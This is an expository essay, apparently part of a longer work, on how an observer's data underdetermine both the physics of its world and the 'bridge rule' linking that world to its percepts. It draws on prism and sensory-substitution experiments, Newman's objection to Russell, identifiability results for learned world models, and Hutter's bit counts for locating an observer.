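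The model fits some experiments much better than others. For reaches in a rotating room, its typical error was 3.8 millimetres, compared with 10.0 for a version that attributed all movement errors to the world and 16.7 for one that attributed them all to the body. For reaches with a weight on the arm, its error was 16.5 millimetres, hardly better than the 17.3 for the world-only version. Berniker and Kording also chose α to fit these already published results, and had to make the simulated room turn five times as fast as the real one. The comparisons support dividing movement errors between the body and the world, but provide little evidence about the exact proportions.

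*Estimating the Relevance of World Disturbances* (2011) applies a later version of the model to shifts in what people see. The model splits a visual rotation into a part that belongs to the body, such as a turn of the head relative to the torso, and a part that the world imposes. It also estimates whether the world's part currently applies, by checking how well a movement fits the prediction without it. If that part seems to be absent, the model leaves its estimate of it almost unchanged, so someone who puts the same glasses on again could adapt faster.

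Many misses have no lasting cause, and correcting for them would make later movements worse. Kim, Chua and Hu (2025), in *Causal inference, prediction and state estimation in sensorimotor learning*, asked 16 adults to slide a stylus towards a target without seeing their hand. On some trials, the cursor's path was shifted by 2 or 4 degrees. On the next reach, participants corrected for about 60% of the shift, or 2.4 degrees after a shift of 4. They corrected for only about 2% of their own random errors, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

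To explain this, Kim and colleagues used causal inference, as in the models of the rubber hand illusion, but added a third signal to sight and the felt position of the arm. The brain keeps a copy of the command it sends to the muscles, and can use it to predict where the hand will actually go, including some of the random error. The model uses all three signals to calculate the probability that something external disturbed the cursor, and scales the correction by that probability. None of three rival models could reproduce how sharply participants separated the two kinds of error. But the model doesn't distinguish a change in the world from a change in the display, since it counts both as external.

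### Inverting spectacles

Prisms that displace the view by a few degrees leave most of the old relation between sight and movement intact. Sachse, Beermann and colleagues (2017) recount a more drastic experiment in *The world is upside down*. In the 1890s the American psychologist George Stratton looked through a short tube of lenses that turned the image upside down and swapped left and right. At first he failed to grasp objects, and his feet seemed to walk on the ceiling. By the end of the experiment, after 87 hours with the lenses, he had moments when the world looked upright. Stratton noted that sight and touch agreed far more strongly during quick, practised movements than when he sat and watched.

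Stratton's lenses made a point at (x, y) appear at (−x, −y), where x is the point's distance to the right of the centre of view and y is its height above the centre. A robot with its camera mounted upside down would need one extra instruction in its bridge program to reverse this change. People need days of practice, and researchers still disagree about how much of the change people ever reverse.

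The strongest claims came from Innsbruck, where Theodor Erismann and Ivo Kohler ran experiments with mirrors and prisms from the 1930s onwards. One device used a mirror to swap only top and bottom, and Sachse and colleagues describe three stages of adapting to it. For the first three days, participants held cups upside down for someone to fill and stepped over lamps that were really on the ceiling. By the fifth day, objects could suddenly turn upright when participants traced them with their hands. From the sixth day, participants reportedly saw everything upright all the time, and when they took the spectacles off, the world looked upside down for a few minutes. Kohler wore reversing spectacles day and night for 124 days.

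In the late 1990s a team in Frankfurt repeated earlier inverted-vision experiments with better tests. Four men, three of them members of the team, wore inverting mirrors or prisms for between six and ten days. The team measured what the men could do, asked what they saw, and scanned their brains, because the men's skills, how things looked to them, and the layout of their visual cortex might not change together.

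By the third day the men could walk without a stick, and later they rode bicycles and found their way through a crowded department store. But delicate work remained slow, and on the last day building a model out of bricks still took twice as long as normal.

None of the men said that the world had turned upright, though they sometimes felt that they themselves were upside down. The team also showed the men pictures of shaded discs. People assume that light comes from above, so a disc that is bright at the top looks like a bump, and the same disc looks like a hollow when turned upside down. Three of the men saw bumps as hollows throughout, while the fourth became inconsistent from the fifth day. All four still read ordinary text more slowly than upside-down text, which the spectacles turned the right way up.

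The team mapped the visual cortex by recording which points responded as a checkered wedge swept around the field of view. In the three men with published figures, 64.5% to 86% of the points responded to roughly the same direction as before the experiment. A complete reversal would have brought the figure close to zero.

These results count heavily against the Innsbruck account of permanent upright vision within a week. The Innsbruck participants were judging familiar scenes, and a person who knows which way a candle flame points may start to describe it as upright even though it looks the same as before. The Frankfurt results do not rule out a slower change over months, like Kohler's. The shading test also depends on an early stage of vision, which could remain inverted even if a later stage adjusted, so the men's own reports and reading times are important evidence.

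An experiment on monkeys did find a change in early visual cortex. After six weeks with prisms that swapped left and right, 43 of 119 cells responded to both sides of the field of view instead of the usual one. But these cells had lost their preference for particular orientations and directions of movement, so the change looks more like damage than a correction.

### A television picture on the skin

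In the 1960s Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues in San Francisco sent a camera's picture to the skin, rather than rearranging the input to the eyes as inverting spectacles do. They built 400 small vibrating pins into the back of a dental chair, in a 20 by 20 grid, 12 millimetres apart. Each pin vibrated when its part of the picture was bright. The person in the chair could aim the television camera, which stood on a tripod, and zoom in. Active Archives' *A vision substitution system*, a web page that quotes the team's 1969 report, describes six blind people who trained extensively with the device.

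*Seeing with the skin*, by White, Saunders and colleagues, reports that by 1970 the team had tested 25 people who were blind from birth, five who had lost their sight later in childhood and more than 50 sighted people. One task was to tell a circle, a square and a triangle apart. With a fixed camera and no feedback, people still scored close to chance after 60 trials. With feedback, they reached 60% correct after 54 trials and took about six seconds per answer. When they could also move the camera, they reached 100% within 54 trials and answered in a second or less.

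Camera control mattered less for some tasks. Six experienced blind users judged whether stripes were vertical or horizontal, and six sighted people did the same from a screen that showed which pins were on. Neither group moved the camera much, and together they made one mistake in 480 judgements. It was harder to judge which edge of a tilted checkerboard was farther away. All the blind users moved the camera for this task, and they got 83% right in an average of 8.4 seconds. The sighted group got 97% right in an average of 2.8 seconds.

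Users also learned to recognise about 25 everyday things, such as a cup and a telephone. They could take 15 minutes to recognise a new object, but often needed less than ten seconds by the fifth time they met it. Some users could describe several objects on a table even when one partly hid another.

People described feelings on their backs when the camera was fixed, but objects in front of them when they moved it themselves. White and colleagues suggested that people attribute a sensation to a stable outside world if it shifts in exact step with the sensor as they move it. Philipona's simulated rat used a similar regularity to find the dimensions of space.

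The position of the pins on the skin seemed to matter little. The grid had a gap down the middle at least twice as wide as the other spaces, but nobody noticed it. A stripe that crossed the picture at a steady speed seemed to move smoothly, although the vibration jumped twice as far at the gap. In terms of a bridge rule, users had come to treat each pin as a place in the camera's view instead of a place on the back.

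The device was less useful outside the laboratory. *Navigation Systems for the Blind and Visually Impaired* (2019) notes that outdoor scenes easily overloaded users with information. Later versions applied weak electric currents to the tongue.

### A belt that points north

A compass belt conveys much less information than a camera picture, and the information is of a kind new to people. The feelSpace belt, from a group in Osnabrück, has a ring of vibrating motors and a digital compass. As *Design of embodied interfaces for engaging spatial cognition* explains, only the motor nearest to north vibrates. A vibration at the front means the wearer is facing north, and one on the right hip means they are facing west. Over several weeks people stopped noticing the vibration but could still use it. In one experiment the belt helped blind wearers point back to the start of a complicated path.

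Sighted people trained with the belt in everyday surroundings, then wore it while exploring a virtual environment. *Improved Spatial Knowledge Acquisition through Sensory Augmentation* (2023) reports that the belt improved their knowledge of compass directions and of where places lay relative to one another. It helped less with learning routes, and people differed widely in how much they gained.

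Wearers also describe changes in how they experience space. In *Learning New Sensorimotor Contingencies* (2016), one wearer said in the sixth week, "Space is getting wider and deeper," and had begun to feel the presence of landmarks that were out of sight. Such remarks are weaker evidence than the navigation tests, because someone who has worn a belt for weeks expects it to do something, and a person can learn a lot about a town without any new kind of sensation.

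### Reading instead of seeing

*How well do you see what you hear?* (2013) notes that some researchers count reading as sensory substitution, since the eyes take over a task of the ears. In *Reading the World through the Skin and Ears*, Deroy and Auvray (2012) used this comparison to argue against the idea that users of sensory substitution devices see. A child learning to read already understands spoken words and learns a second way to reach the same meanings, but still sees the letters as shapes. On this view, a person using a substitution device likewise learns a code that links touches or sounds to objects and places they already know about.

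The comparison fits the vOICe well. This device scans a camera image from left to right and turns it into sound, with higher pitches for higher positions and louder sounds for brighter areas. A rising pitch does not resemble a diagonal line, so users have to learn the code. They recognise new objects faster if they have trained with objects from the same categories, which suggests that they draw on what they know about objects as well as on the sounds. Deroy and Auvray add that people using such devices are slower and less accurate than people using their ordinary senses, and that nobody had shown that they could follow several objects at once, which sighted people do easily.

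Deroy and Auvray also doubt the reports that sensations move from the skin to the outside world. The most quoted report comes from a philosophy student, who was not a naive participant, and most of the others are also people's own descriptions, not backed by independent tests.

Deroy and Auvray's comparison with reading is more convincing for the vOICe than for the tactile chair. Some of the chair's users ducked when someone turned the zoom lever and the picture on their back suddenly grew, whereas people don't duck when they read that a ball is approaching. White and colleagues mention the ducking only in passing and did not measure it, but it suggests that people respond to some patterns on the skin without first decoding them. Deroy and Auvray accept that touch and sight already share information about shape, which makes this kind of device easier to learn.

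### Body maps after amputation

A person could learn a new code without a large change in how the brain represents the body. The primary somatosensory cortex, a strip across the top of the brain, maps the body, with the area for the hand close to the area for the lips. Experiments on monkeys had suggested that when a hand is missing, the hand's area starts to respond to the face. Many neuroscientists concluded that the adult brain reassigns unused territory on a large scale.

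Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025), in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, tested this by scanning the same people before and after they lost an arm. Over seven years, the researchers recruited 18 candidates but could complete the tests with only three. After the amputation, all three could still feel the missing hand and try to move its fingers, and the muscles in the remaining part of the arm contracted when they tried.

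Schone and colleagues scanned people's brains while they moved each finger in turn before an amputation, and again while they moved each missing finger afterwards. The activity stayed in almost the same places. A program trained on the earlier scans to tell which finger a person was moving could still identify movements of the missing fingers. Its accuracy was about 90% for one person a year and a half after amputation and 67% for another after five years, though the second person already had poor control of the fingers before the operation. The activity for the lips did not spread into the hand's area, and 26 people who had lost an arm an average of 23.5 years earlier showed a similar layout.

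The patterns for individual fingers may have become slightly less distinct in some of the three participants. But the map as a whole survived without any signals from the hand, and Schone and colleagues think that the brain's commands to move may help maintain it. Kikkert, Kolasinski and colleagues (2016), in *Revealing the neural fingerprints of a missing hand*, had already found separate areas for the missing fingers decades after amputation, but they had no scans from before the amputation, so they could not compare these areas with the original map.

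The relation between an area of cortex and a feeling is more stable in some areas than in others. Deroy and Auvray describe an experiment in which researchers stimulated people's visual cortex with magnetic pulses before and after training with a tongue device. Before training, nobody felt a touch. Afterwards, three of eight people who had been blind from an early age, and one of five who had lost their sight later, felt something on the tongue.

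## Why data underdetermine physics and bridge rule together

Someone who misses a target while wearing prism glasses can find out from further attempts whether to blame their arm or the world. No such test can decide between explanations that imply all the same future percepts. In the ring of eight cells, for example, the pattern moves one cell to the right at every step while the reader stays at cell 3. The reader would perceive the same sequence if the pattern were frozen and the reader started at cell 3 and moved one cell to the left at every step.

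Let s(i) be the starting value of cell i, and let the numbering wrap around, so that the cell to the left of cell 0 is cell 7. After t steps,

moving pattern, fixed reader: cell 3 holds s(3 − t)

frozen pattern, moving reader: the reader is at cell 3 − t, which holds s(3 − t)

After five steps, 3 − t is −2, which wraps around to cell 6. The percept is a 1 whether the value that started in cell 6 has moved to cell 3 or the reader has moved to cell 6.

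If the pattern moves, the world program W contains the starting pattern and a law of motion, and the bridge program B contains only an address. If the pattern is frozen, W contains the starting pattern and a law that nothing changes, while B contains an address, a clock and an instruction to step left. The pattern and the reader can also both move. If the pattern moves three cells to the right per step and the reader moves two, the percepts are the same, because the data determine only how the pattern moves relative to the reader.

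### Relabelling the states of a world

The same trick works in any world. Let T be the law that takes each state to the next one, and let O be the readout that takes each state to a percept. A relabelling g gives every state a new name and never gives two states the same name, so g⁻¹ can translate the new names back. Now define

new law: gTg⁻¹

new readout: Og⁻¹

These expressions apply from right to left. The new law translates a state back to its old name, applies the old law, and translates the result into the new names. If the old world starts in state s, the new one starts in g(s). After two steps, the new percept is

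(Og⁻¹)(gTg⁻¹)(gTg⁻¹)g(s) = OTT(s)

Each g⁻¹ cancels the g next to it, which leaves the old percept. The same happens after any number of steps. The frozen ring is an example if the state includes a clock. The relabelling then moves the pattern back one cell to the left for each step the clock has counted.

Suppose a world cycles through four states in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. States 1 and 2 read as yellow, and states 3 and 4 as grey. If g swaps the names 2 and 3, the states cycle in the order 1, 3, 2, 4 under the new law, and states 1 and 3 read as yellow under the new readout.

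| Step | Old state | New state | Percept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | yellow |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | yellow |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | grey |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | grey |

Four states have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 relabellings, including the one that changes nothing. These give six different laws, one for each way to put four states in a cycle, and each law comes with four different readouts. The ring has 256 possible patterns, and the number of ways to relabel them has 507 digits.

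Cai's two hypotheses about coloured tiles were easier to tell apart because they predicted different next colours. In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, Bensinger hoped that designers could build a reasoner robust enough to recover quickly from mistaken bridge predictions. A relabelled pair of law and readout makes a mistaken prediction only when the original pair does.

The 24 relabellings describe either one world or 24, depending on what the state names mean. If the numbers 1 to 4 are just names, all 24 describe the same world. If the numbers stand for four arrangements of charge in a chip, swapping 2 and 3 changes which arrangement follows which, so the relabellings describe different worlds. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) argues that exact recovery is rarely the right target for a learned model of the world, and proposes treating two models as equivalent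 if they differ only in ways that preserve the relevant meaning. By that standard, a robot can ignore the differences between the 24 descriptions if it only has to forecast its readings, but not if it has to forecast what heating the chip will do.

### Empty worlds and overfull ones

Relabelling keeps the number of states the same, but a designer can also move nearly all the content from W into B. At one extreme, W contains only a ticking clock, while B contains the list 10001110 and returns the next item at each tick. Bensinger's single apricot, with a separate rule tying each atom to an experience, is a world of this kind. All the forecasts come from B, and W would fit any other data equally well.

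At the other extreme, W contains every possibility. Suppose it generates 256 separate rings, one for each possible starting pattern. Generating every pattern takes a shorter program than specifying most long patterns, so W no longer has to store eight particular bits. But B now needs eight bits to specify a ring, as well as three to specify a cell, so the saving disappears. The 11 bits give 2,048 addresses but only 256 different streams of percepts, each of which occurs at eight addresses. Even a reasoner that accepts this W can't tell from its percepts which of the eight it occupies. The general form of such a world is a program that runs all possible programs.

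### Newman's objection to Russell

Philosophers encountered this problem long before anyone tried to program a reasoner. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell assumed that different percepts have different causes. If someone hears two notes of different pitch, two different stimuli must have reached their ear, and a series of pitches must correspond to a series of stimuli. Russell inferred that people can know the structure of the outside world but not its intrinsic qualities. *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), by the mathematician Max Newman, compared this knowledge to what a blind man could learn about a picture from other people's descriptions.

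Two systems have the same structure if someone can pair up their members so that related members of one always correspond to related members of the other. One of Newman's examples is a group of four people, each of whom knows exactly two of the others. Four dots on a circle, with lines between neighbours, have the same structure.

Newman objected that Russell's theory allowed people to know only that some relation gives the world a certain structure. Any collection of the right size satisfies that description. For example, we can define a relation that links a lemon to a spoon, the spoon to a shoe, the shoe to a coin and the coin to the lemon. These four objects then have the same structure as the four acquaintances. Russell's claim therefore conveys only how many things the world contains. *Is Structure Not Enough* notes that people should have to discover facts about the outside world by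 observation, but under Russell's theory logic alone establishes everything except the number of things.

Newman argued that the problem remains even if Russell meant only real relations, not made-up ones like the relation between the lemon and the spoon. His example was four objects named a, α, β and γ. Having names from different alphabets is a real relation, and it links a to each of the other three. Requiring the relation to be important doesn't help either, because people who know only which things a relation links can't compare its importance with that of another relation that links the same things.

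Newman concluded that people must know at least one relation directly, such as what it is for two events to be next to each other in space and time. The claim that the world has a certain structure under that relation could be false, so it is informative. He also saw that once Russell allowed direct knowledge of one thing besides structure, a critic could ask why people don't know other such things directly too. Readers usually take a letter that Russell sent Newman in April 1928 as a concession, but Landini (2018) argues in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* that a crucial "not" is missing from the letter's text.

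The objection succeeds if the reasoner knows only that "some law" makes its world's four states form a cycle, because that is true of any four states. It is weaker if the reasoner knows the law up to a relabelling of the states. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* separates two similar readings of Russell and finds that knowledge of the second kind is far from trivial. If the readout is fixed, the percepts yellow, yellow, grey, grey exclude some laws, such as one under which states 1 and 2 alternate forever and so do states 3 and 4. But a readout with changing internal states could produce the same percepts under that law by supplying the missing states.

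### Preferring simple pairs

The two-part prior from earlier gives each pair of programs a weight that halves with every additional bit. Specifying a typical relabelling of the ring's 256 patterns takes about 1,684 bits, so almost all the scrambled worlds start with negligible weight.

The frozen ring is a harder case because it is simple too. The instruction to move by one cell has to appear in either W or B, and its length depends on the computer used to define the prior. If the computer has a short command for shifting a pattern, the moving-pattern version might be three bits shorter than the frozen one, which gives it starting odds of 8 to 1. On a computer with a short command for stepping a pointer, the odds might be 1 to 8. Enough data would eventually outweigh this difference if the two versions predicted different percepts. But they give every percept the same probability, so Bayes'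 rule multiplies both weights by the same factor, and the odds on each computer are unchanged even after a million percepts. Different Solomonoff priors therefore need not converge on which of two equivalent worlds is real, even though their forecasts converge.

A designer could also cap the length of the bridge rule, B. A six-bit limit allows the four-bit rule "cell 3" but excludes a literal list of eight percepts, and with it the empty world. However, a cap can also exclude the true hypothesis. In the earlier bit count for Cai, only Hypothesis A's bridge would fit under the cap, although the two-part prior strongly favours Hypothesis B. A cap could also exclude the true bridge rule for a robot that compresses its camera images, because that rule has to include the decompression.

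A cap also doesn't remove every rival. In a mirror image of the ring, the pattern moves left and the reader is at cell 5. The percepts are the same, and "cell 5" is exactly as long as "cell 3", so a cap can't exclude one and keep the other.

### Experiments, extra sensors and a physical reader

Suppose the reasoner has a command that locks the reader in place. After the command, the percepts should stop changing if the reader was moving over a frozen pattern, but keep changing if the pattern was moving and the reader was already still. The reasoner can therefore tell the two versions apart, provided it already knows what the command does. If it doesn't, constant percepts could mean that the command stopped either the reader or the pattern.

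In general, each command c has its own law T_c. Replacing every T_c with gT_cg⁻¹ gives the same percepts for every sequence of commands. Experiments can therefore eliminate any pair that predicts the wrong response to a command, but not one that relabels the commands' effects along with everything else.

A second reader at cell 6 helps little, because the moving-pattern and frozen versions each need one more address. The frozen version can use the same instruction to move both readers to the left. A sensor that reported the reader's own position would be more useful, but the reasoner would then have to trust its bridge rule for that sensor.

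In the frozen version, nothing in W makes the reader move. A designer could therefore require the reader to be a physical object in W that follows W's laws. This requirement excludes the empty world, which has no reader, and any B that relies on a list of percepts that no memory cell holds. But the frozen version meets it if W also includes a law that readers move to the left. The relabelling then applies to the reader as well as the pattern.

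*Are observers reducible to structures?* (Stoica, 2023) makes this argument about physics in general. In quantum mechanics, an operator called the Hamiltonian determines how a system's state changes over time. Some changes of description commute with the Hamiltonian, meaning that applying the two in either order gives the same result. Such a relabelling leaves the law unchanged, so gTg⁻¹ = T. Any structure that could make up an observer under one description can also exist under the other, and would develop in the same way. Observers under the two descriptions would agree about the laws but could disagree about which quantities are positions in space.

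Stoica argues that if all these structures were observers, their memories would match the outside world no better than random guesses. People's memories are much more accurate than that, so he concludes that observers must be more than structure. His argument depends on counting any observer-like pattern as an observer, whichever description it appears under. Someone with a stricter account of when a physical process carries out a computation, such as the one Kosoy and Appel use to locate the agent, could reject that assumption.

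### The size of a filmed room

Engineers face the same problem when they reconstruct a scene from a single moving camera. In suitable units, a point X metres to the side of the camera and Z metres in front of it appears at X/Z in the image. A lemon 0.5 metres to the right and 2 metres ahead appears at 0.5/2, or 0.25. If the robot rolls 0.1 metres to the right, the lemon appears at 0.4/2, or 0.2.

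If everything were ten times as large, the lemon would be 5 metres to the right and 20 metres ahead, and the robot would roll one metre. The lemon would still appear at 0.25 and then at 0.2. The images can reveal the shape of the room and of the robot's route, but not their size, which is why film-makers can use miniature sets. Here the relabelling multiplies every length by ten and leaves the readout unchanged.

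The robot can determine the scale if something else supplies a length, such as a counter on its wheels or a second camera at a measured distance from the first. Any error in that length carries over to every other distance the robot estimates. If a wheel has worn down by 5% and the robot doesn't know it, the whole room will seem about 5% larger than it is.

A robot can also use known physics to work out the scale. A lemon that rolls off a one-metre table takes about 0.45 seconds to reach the floor. In the enlarged room it would fall ten metres, which takes about 1.4 seconds, so a robot with a clock can tell the rooms apart if it knows the strength of gravity. If it has to learn the strength of gravity from the same video, it could also explain a fall of 0.45 seconds by assuming that the room is the enlarged one and gravity is ten times as strong.

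### What learned models can recover

Machine-learning researchers study underdetermination in models with latent variables, which are hidden quantities that generate the data. For a set of images, the latent variables might be the position of a lemon and the brightness of a lamp. A model is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it up to a stated set of relabellings.

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a limit on what can be learned from images without labels or any order in time. If a world has two or more independent latent variables, infinitely many transformations mix every variable with every other and still leave their joint distribution unchanged. For example, if z₁ and z₂ are independent and both follow the standard bell curve, then (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are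 also independent and follow the same curve. A model can use these mixtures as its variables and still generate the same images by undoing the mixing.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets, using six methods meant to separate the variables. The random starting point and the training settings seemed to matter more than the method. The researchers needed the true values to tell which models had separated the variables well.

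Video contains more information, because latent variables usually change only a little between frames. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, analysed a method that trains a network to give neighbouring frames similar descriptions, while keeping the descriptions spread out in a bell curve. If a latent variable's values in neighbouring frames have a correlation of 0.9, a plain copy of the variable does too, but a purely quadratic feature has a correlation of only 0.81 and a purely cubic one 0.729. Any bending of the variables makes neighbouring descriptions less alike, so the training favours descriptions that don't distort them. Klindt and colleagues proved that if the latent variables follow bell curves, the best possible network recovers them up to a rotation or reflection. Within the class of worlds they studied, this guarantee holds for no other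 distribution.

In simulations that met these conditions, the recovery scored above 0.999 out of 1 with as many as 2,048 latent variables. On a simulated robot arm with two joints, the score reached 0.95 when the poses were drawn at random from a bell curve, but it never exceeded 0.5 when they came from an arm pursuing goals. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell from observations alone whether the real world's latent variables follow bell curves.

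The remaining rotation does not affect a planner that uses only distances, because rotating a space leaves the distances in it unchanged. But it is a problem for a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left without moving a knife, an example from *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026). If one learned variable mixes the positions of the cup and the knife, changing it moves both.

Zheng and colleagues remove the rotation by looking at which observed quantities each latent variable affects. Suppose one sensor responds only to the cup and another only to the knife, giving two dependencies. If the learned variables are equal mixtures of the two positions, both sensors depend on both variables, giving four. The method chooses the rotation with the fewest dependencies. Zheng and colleagues proved that this recovers every latent variable up to order and sign, as long as no two of them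 affect exactly the same observed quantities and no effects cancel out in certain ways. This is a useful form of the appeal to several sensors, but the result depends heavily on these assumptions. If the mixtures were the world's real variables, the sensors would give the same data and the method would still return the separate positions.

A model can also be accurate about everything a robot normally does and still be wrong about what would happen if it did something else. Suppose the robot always pushes a cart with a force of 0.3 times the cart's position, and the next position is always 0.8 times the last. The rule "half the position plus the push" fits these data, since 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. So does "0.2 times the position plus twice the push", since 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. The two rules give different predictions if the robot pushes with any other force.

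In *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) showed that random variation in the robot's actions can separate the cart's own behaviour from the effect of the push. This works less well when the variation is small. If the random part of the action has a standard deviation of σ, a model with a small error on ordinary actions can have an error 1/σ² times as large on a wider range of actions. When σ is 0.1, that factor is 100.

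Even with enough variation, Zhang and colleagues recover a linear law A for normally distributed variables only as QAQᵀ, where Q is an unknown rotation or reflection. Qᵀ undoes Q, so this is the relabelling gTg⁻¹ again. They fix the scale of the learned variables by requiring each to have a standard deviation of 1. That works as a convention, but the robot with the moving camera couldn't use it to work out how many metres are in one unit.

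Other theorems use changes in the world instead of the robot's actions. *Meta-iLaD* (2026) shows that if the laws governing the latent variables differ enough between environments, a learner can recover the variables up to their order and a separate invertible transformation of each, which may stretch some parts of a variable's range more than others. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) recovers the network of causes among the variables, but each variable may remain mixed with some of its direct causes. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) points out that with such ambiguity, a variable's numerical value has no stable meaning.

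All of these guarantees depend on assumptions about the hidden world or how it produces the data. Zhang and colleagues, for example, assume that every observation contains the world's full state, which is false if the lemon is in a closed cupboard. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) shows that if a model can adjust both how hidden quantities affect the observations and how those quantities are distributed, exact recovery fails for almost every setting of the model. This is because a change in the hidden distribution can offset a small change in the rule for the observations. Fixing the hidden distribution's average, its spread and any finite number of similar properties does not help. Even the number of hidden quantities can be ambiguous.

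## How many bits it takes to locate an observer

The theorems on learned models all depend on assumptions about the hidden world. A designer could try to avoid such assumptions by generating every possible world at once, as the ring program did on a small scale with its 256 patterns. The bridge rule then needs a locator, the part that picks out one observer's data from everything else. The locator's length counts toward the theory's total length, as the length of the laws does.

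### A program that runs every program

*A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (Schmidhuber, 1997) describes a short program that generates every computable universe. It lists all possible programs, starting with the shortest, and runs them in turns. The first program gets every second step, the second gets every second step of those that remain, and so on, so the order begins 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. Many programs never stop, so the next one starts without waiting for earlier ones to finish. If any program computes our universe, every moment of our history eventually appears in the output.

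This schedule is very slow for programs far down the list. A 10-bit program comes after the thousandth place, so it gets less than one step in 2^1000. Three years later, Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* gave a faster method that works in phases. In phase i, it runs every program of length ℓ ≤ i for 2^(i − ℓ) steps. The 10-bit program now gets 4 steps in phase 12 and 1,024 in phase 20, roughly a thousandth of the total.

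As with the ring's patterns, generating all universes takes less information than generating most individual ones. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string itself.

But this output alone can't be used for prediction. If the robot has just read "yellow", robots with the same past read "yellow" next in some of the generated universes and "grey" in others.

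Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, considers an even simpler program that shows the difficulty more clearly. It counts in binary and joins the numbers into one long string: 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on. Every finite string of bits occurs somewhere in it, including a full record of our universe if that record is finite. The eight percepts from the ring, 10001110, are the binary form of 142, so they are the 142nd number in the list. But this means that their address, written in binary, is identical to the data. Some strings also occur earlier, across the join between two numbers, but the 256 possible eight-bit strings still need 256 different addresses. The address also doesn't help predict the ninth percept, because the list contains both 100011100 and 100011101.

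To get predictions, Schmidhuber gave the universes unequal probabilities, favouring those with short programs or, in his later paper, those that a computer can generate quickly. Observers can then ask which of the universes that contain them is the most probable, but the answer does not give their location within it.

### Hutter's criterion

Hutter added the place. He calls a theory complete if it consists of two programs, one that generates the universe, q, and one that takes this universe as input and returns the observer's data, s. These correspond to the world program W and the bridge program B, and Hutter published them four years before Bensinger's first post on bridge hypotheses. Among all pairs that reproduce the data so far, he chooses the one with the smallest value of

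Length(q) + Length(s)

Apart from details of coding, this is the pair with the largest weight under the two-part prior.

Hutter guesses that a program for the standard model of particle physics, together with gravity, would fill about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes. He thinks the shortest version might be a tenth as long, or 16,000 bits. A program for string theory would be about the same length. The theory is more elegant, but it allows many universes, depending on how its extra dimensions are curled up, and the program would have to specify the right one.

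| Theory | Length of the theory itself | What the locator must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model with gravity | perhaps 16,000 to 160,000 bits | the observer's place |
| String theory | shorter | the choice of extra dimensions and the observer's place |
| All computable universes | very short | a program for our universe and the observer's place |
| All binary numbers in order | shortest of all | a record of the whole universe |

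The last theory ranks worst because its locator is enormous. The program that runs all programs ranks much better. Given a good pair (q, s), the instruction "find the output of q, then apply s" serves as a locator for this program. This adds only a fixed number of bits to the total and leaves the predictions unchanged. Running every universe therefore adds little to the total, but physicists still have to find q. *Observer localization in multiverse theories* (2011) goes further and claims that including the locator is sufficient, as well as necessary, to keep a theory of everything from becoming a theory of nothing.

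Theories that are incomplete or involve chance require extra bits. A theory that gets some observations wrong needs a table of corrections, and one that gives the data a probability P needs another log₂(1/P) bits to specify what actually happened. For a thousand quantum events with even odds, that is 1,000 bits. If every outcome occurs in some branch of the universe, the theory no longer has to specify the outcomes, but the locator needs 1,000 bits to specify the observer's branch (leaving aside how much weight each branch deserves).

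Hutter also offers a proof that simpler theories are more likely to predict correctly. He assumes that all computable universes exist and that the observer is equally likely to be in the universe generated by any program up to some very large length L. Adding unread bits to the end of a program doesn't change its output, so a universe whose shortest program has length l accounts for about 2^(L − l) of the programs. A universe whose shortest program is 100 bits long therefore has about 1,024 times as many programs as one whose shortest is 110 bits.

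To keep the proof simple, Hutter assumes that the observer sees the entire universe, so s is not needed. The proof supports counting the length of the laws. Counting the length of the locator in the same way requires the further assumption that the observer's program is also drawn at random, which is one of Hutter's premises.

### An address in space and time

The observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10^80 cubic metres and an age of about 4 × 10^17 seconds. Multiplying these gives 1.6 × 10^98 combinations of one cubic metre and one second, and specifying one of them takes

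log₂(1.6 × 10^98) ≈ 326 bits

About 268 of these bits specify the place and 58 specify the time. The figure is slightly too high because it is based on a constant volume, although the universe used to be smaller.

A more precise address takes more bits. The Planck length, 1.6 × 10^(−35) metres, and the Planck time, 5.4 × 10^(−44) seconds, are roughly the scales below which physicists expect ordinary ideas of space and time to fail. Reaching this precision takes another 347 bits for the position within the cubic metre and 144 for the moment within the second, for a total of about 817 bits. That is still only 102 bytes, or about 5% of Hutter's lower figure for the laws of physics.

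Landmarks can shorten the address. Hutter estimates that about 3 × 10^22 stars have ever existed, so if the locator sorts them by age, the Sun's number takes 75 bits. Choosing the Earth from eight planets takes 3 bits, and choosing one person from seven billion takes 33. The total is 111 bits, but this covers only people alive at one time, so the address also needs a date. Numbering the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived would take 37 bits instead of 33 and make the date unnecessary.

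Coordinates take more bits than landmarks because they give every cubic metre of empty space its own address. The world program already determines where the stars are, so a landmark rule only has to distinguish one star from the others. But the rule also needs code to recognise a star, a planet and a person in a description that may contain only particles. Hutter's 111 bits leave out this code. His landmarks save 215 bits, or about 27 bytes, over the 326-bit address, and a program that finds people among particles could not plausibly be that short.

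Landmarks seem to work better than coordinates when the observer has to be followed over time. The Earth moves around the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second, so B needs a rule that follows the robot's register, and the code that recognises a register can also search for one. Suppose the history of the universe contains 10^30 such registers. Giving the register's position in a list of them takes about 100 bits and identifies the register itself, not just the cubic metre around it.

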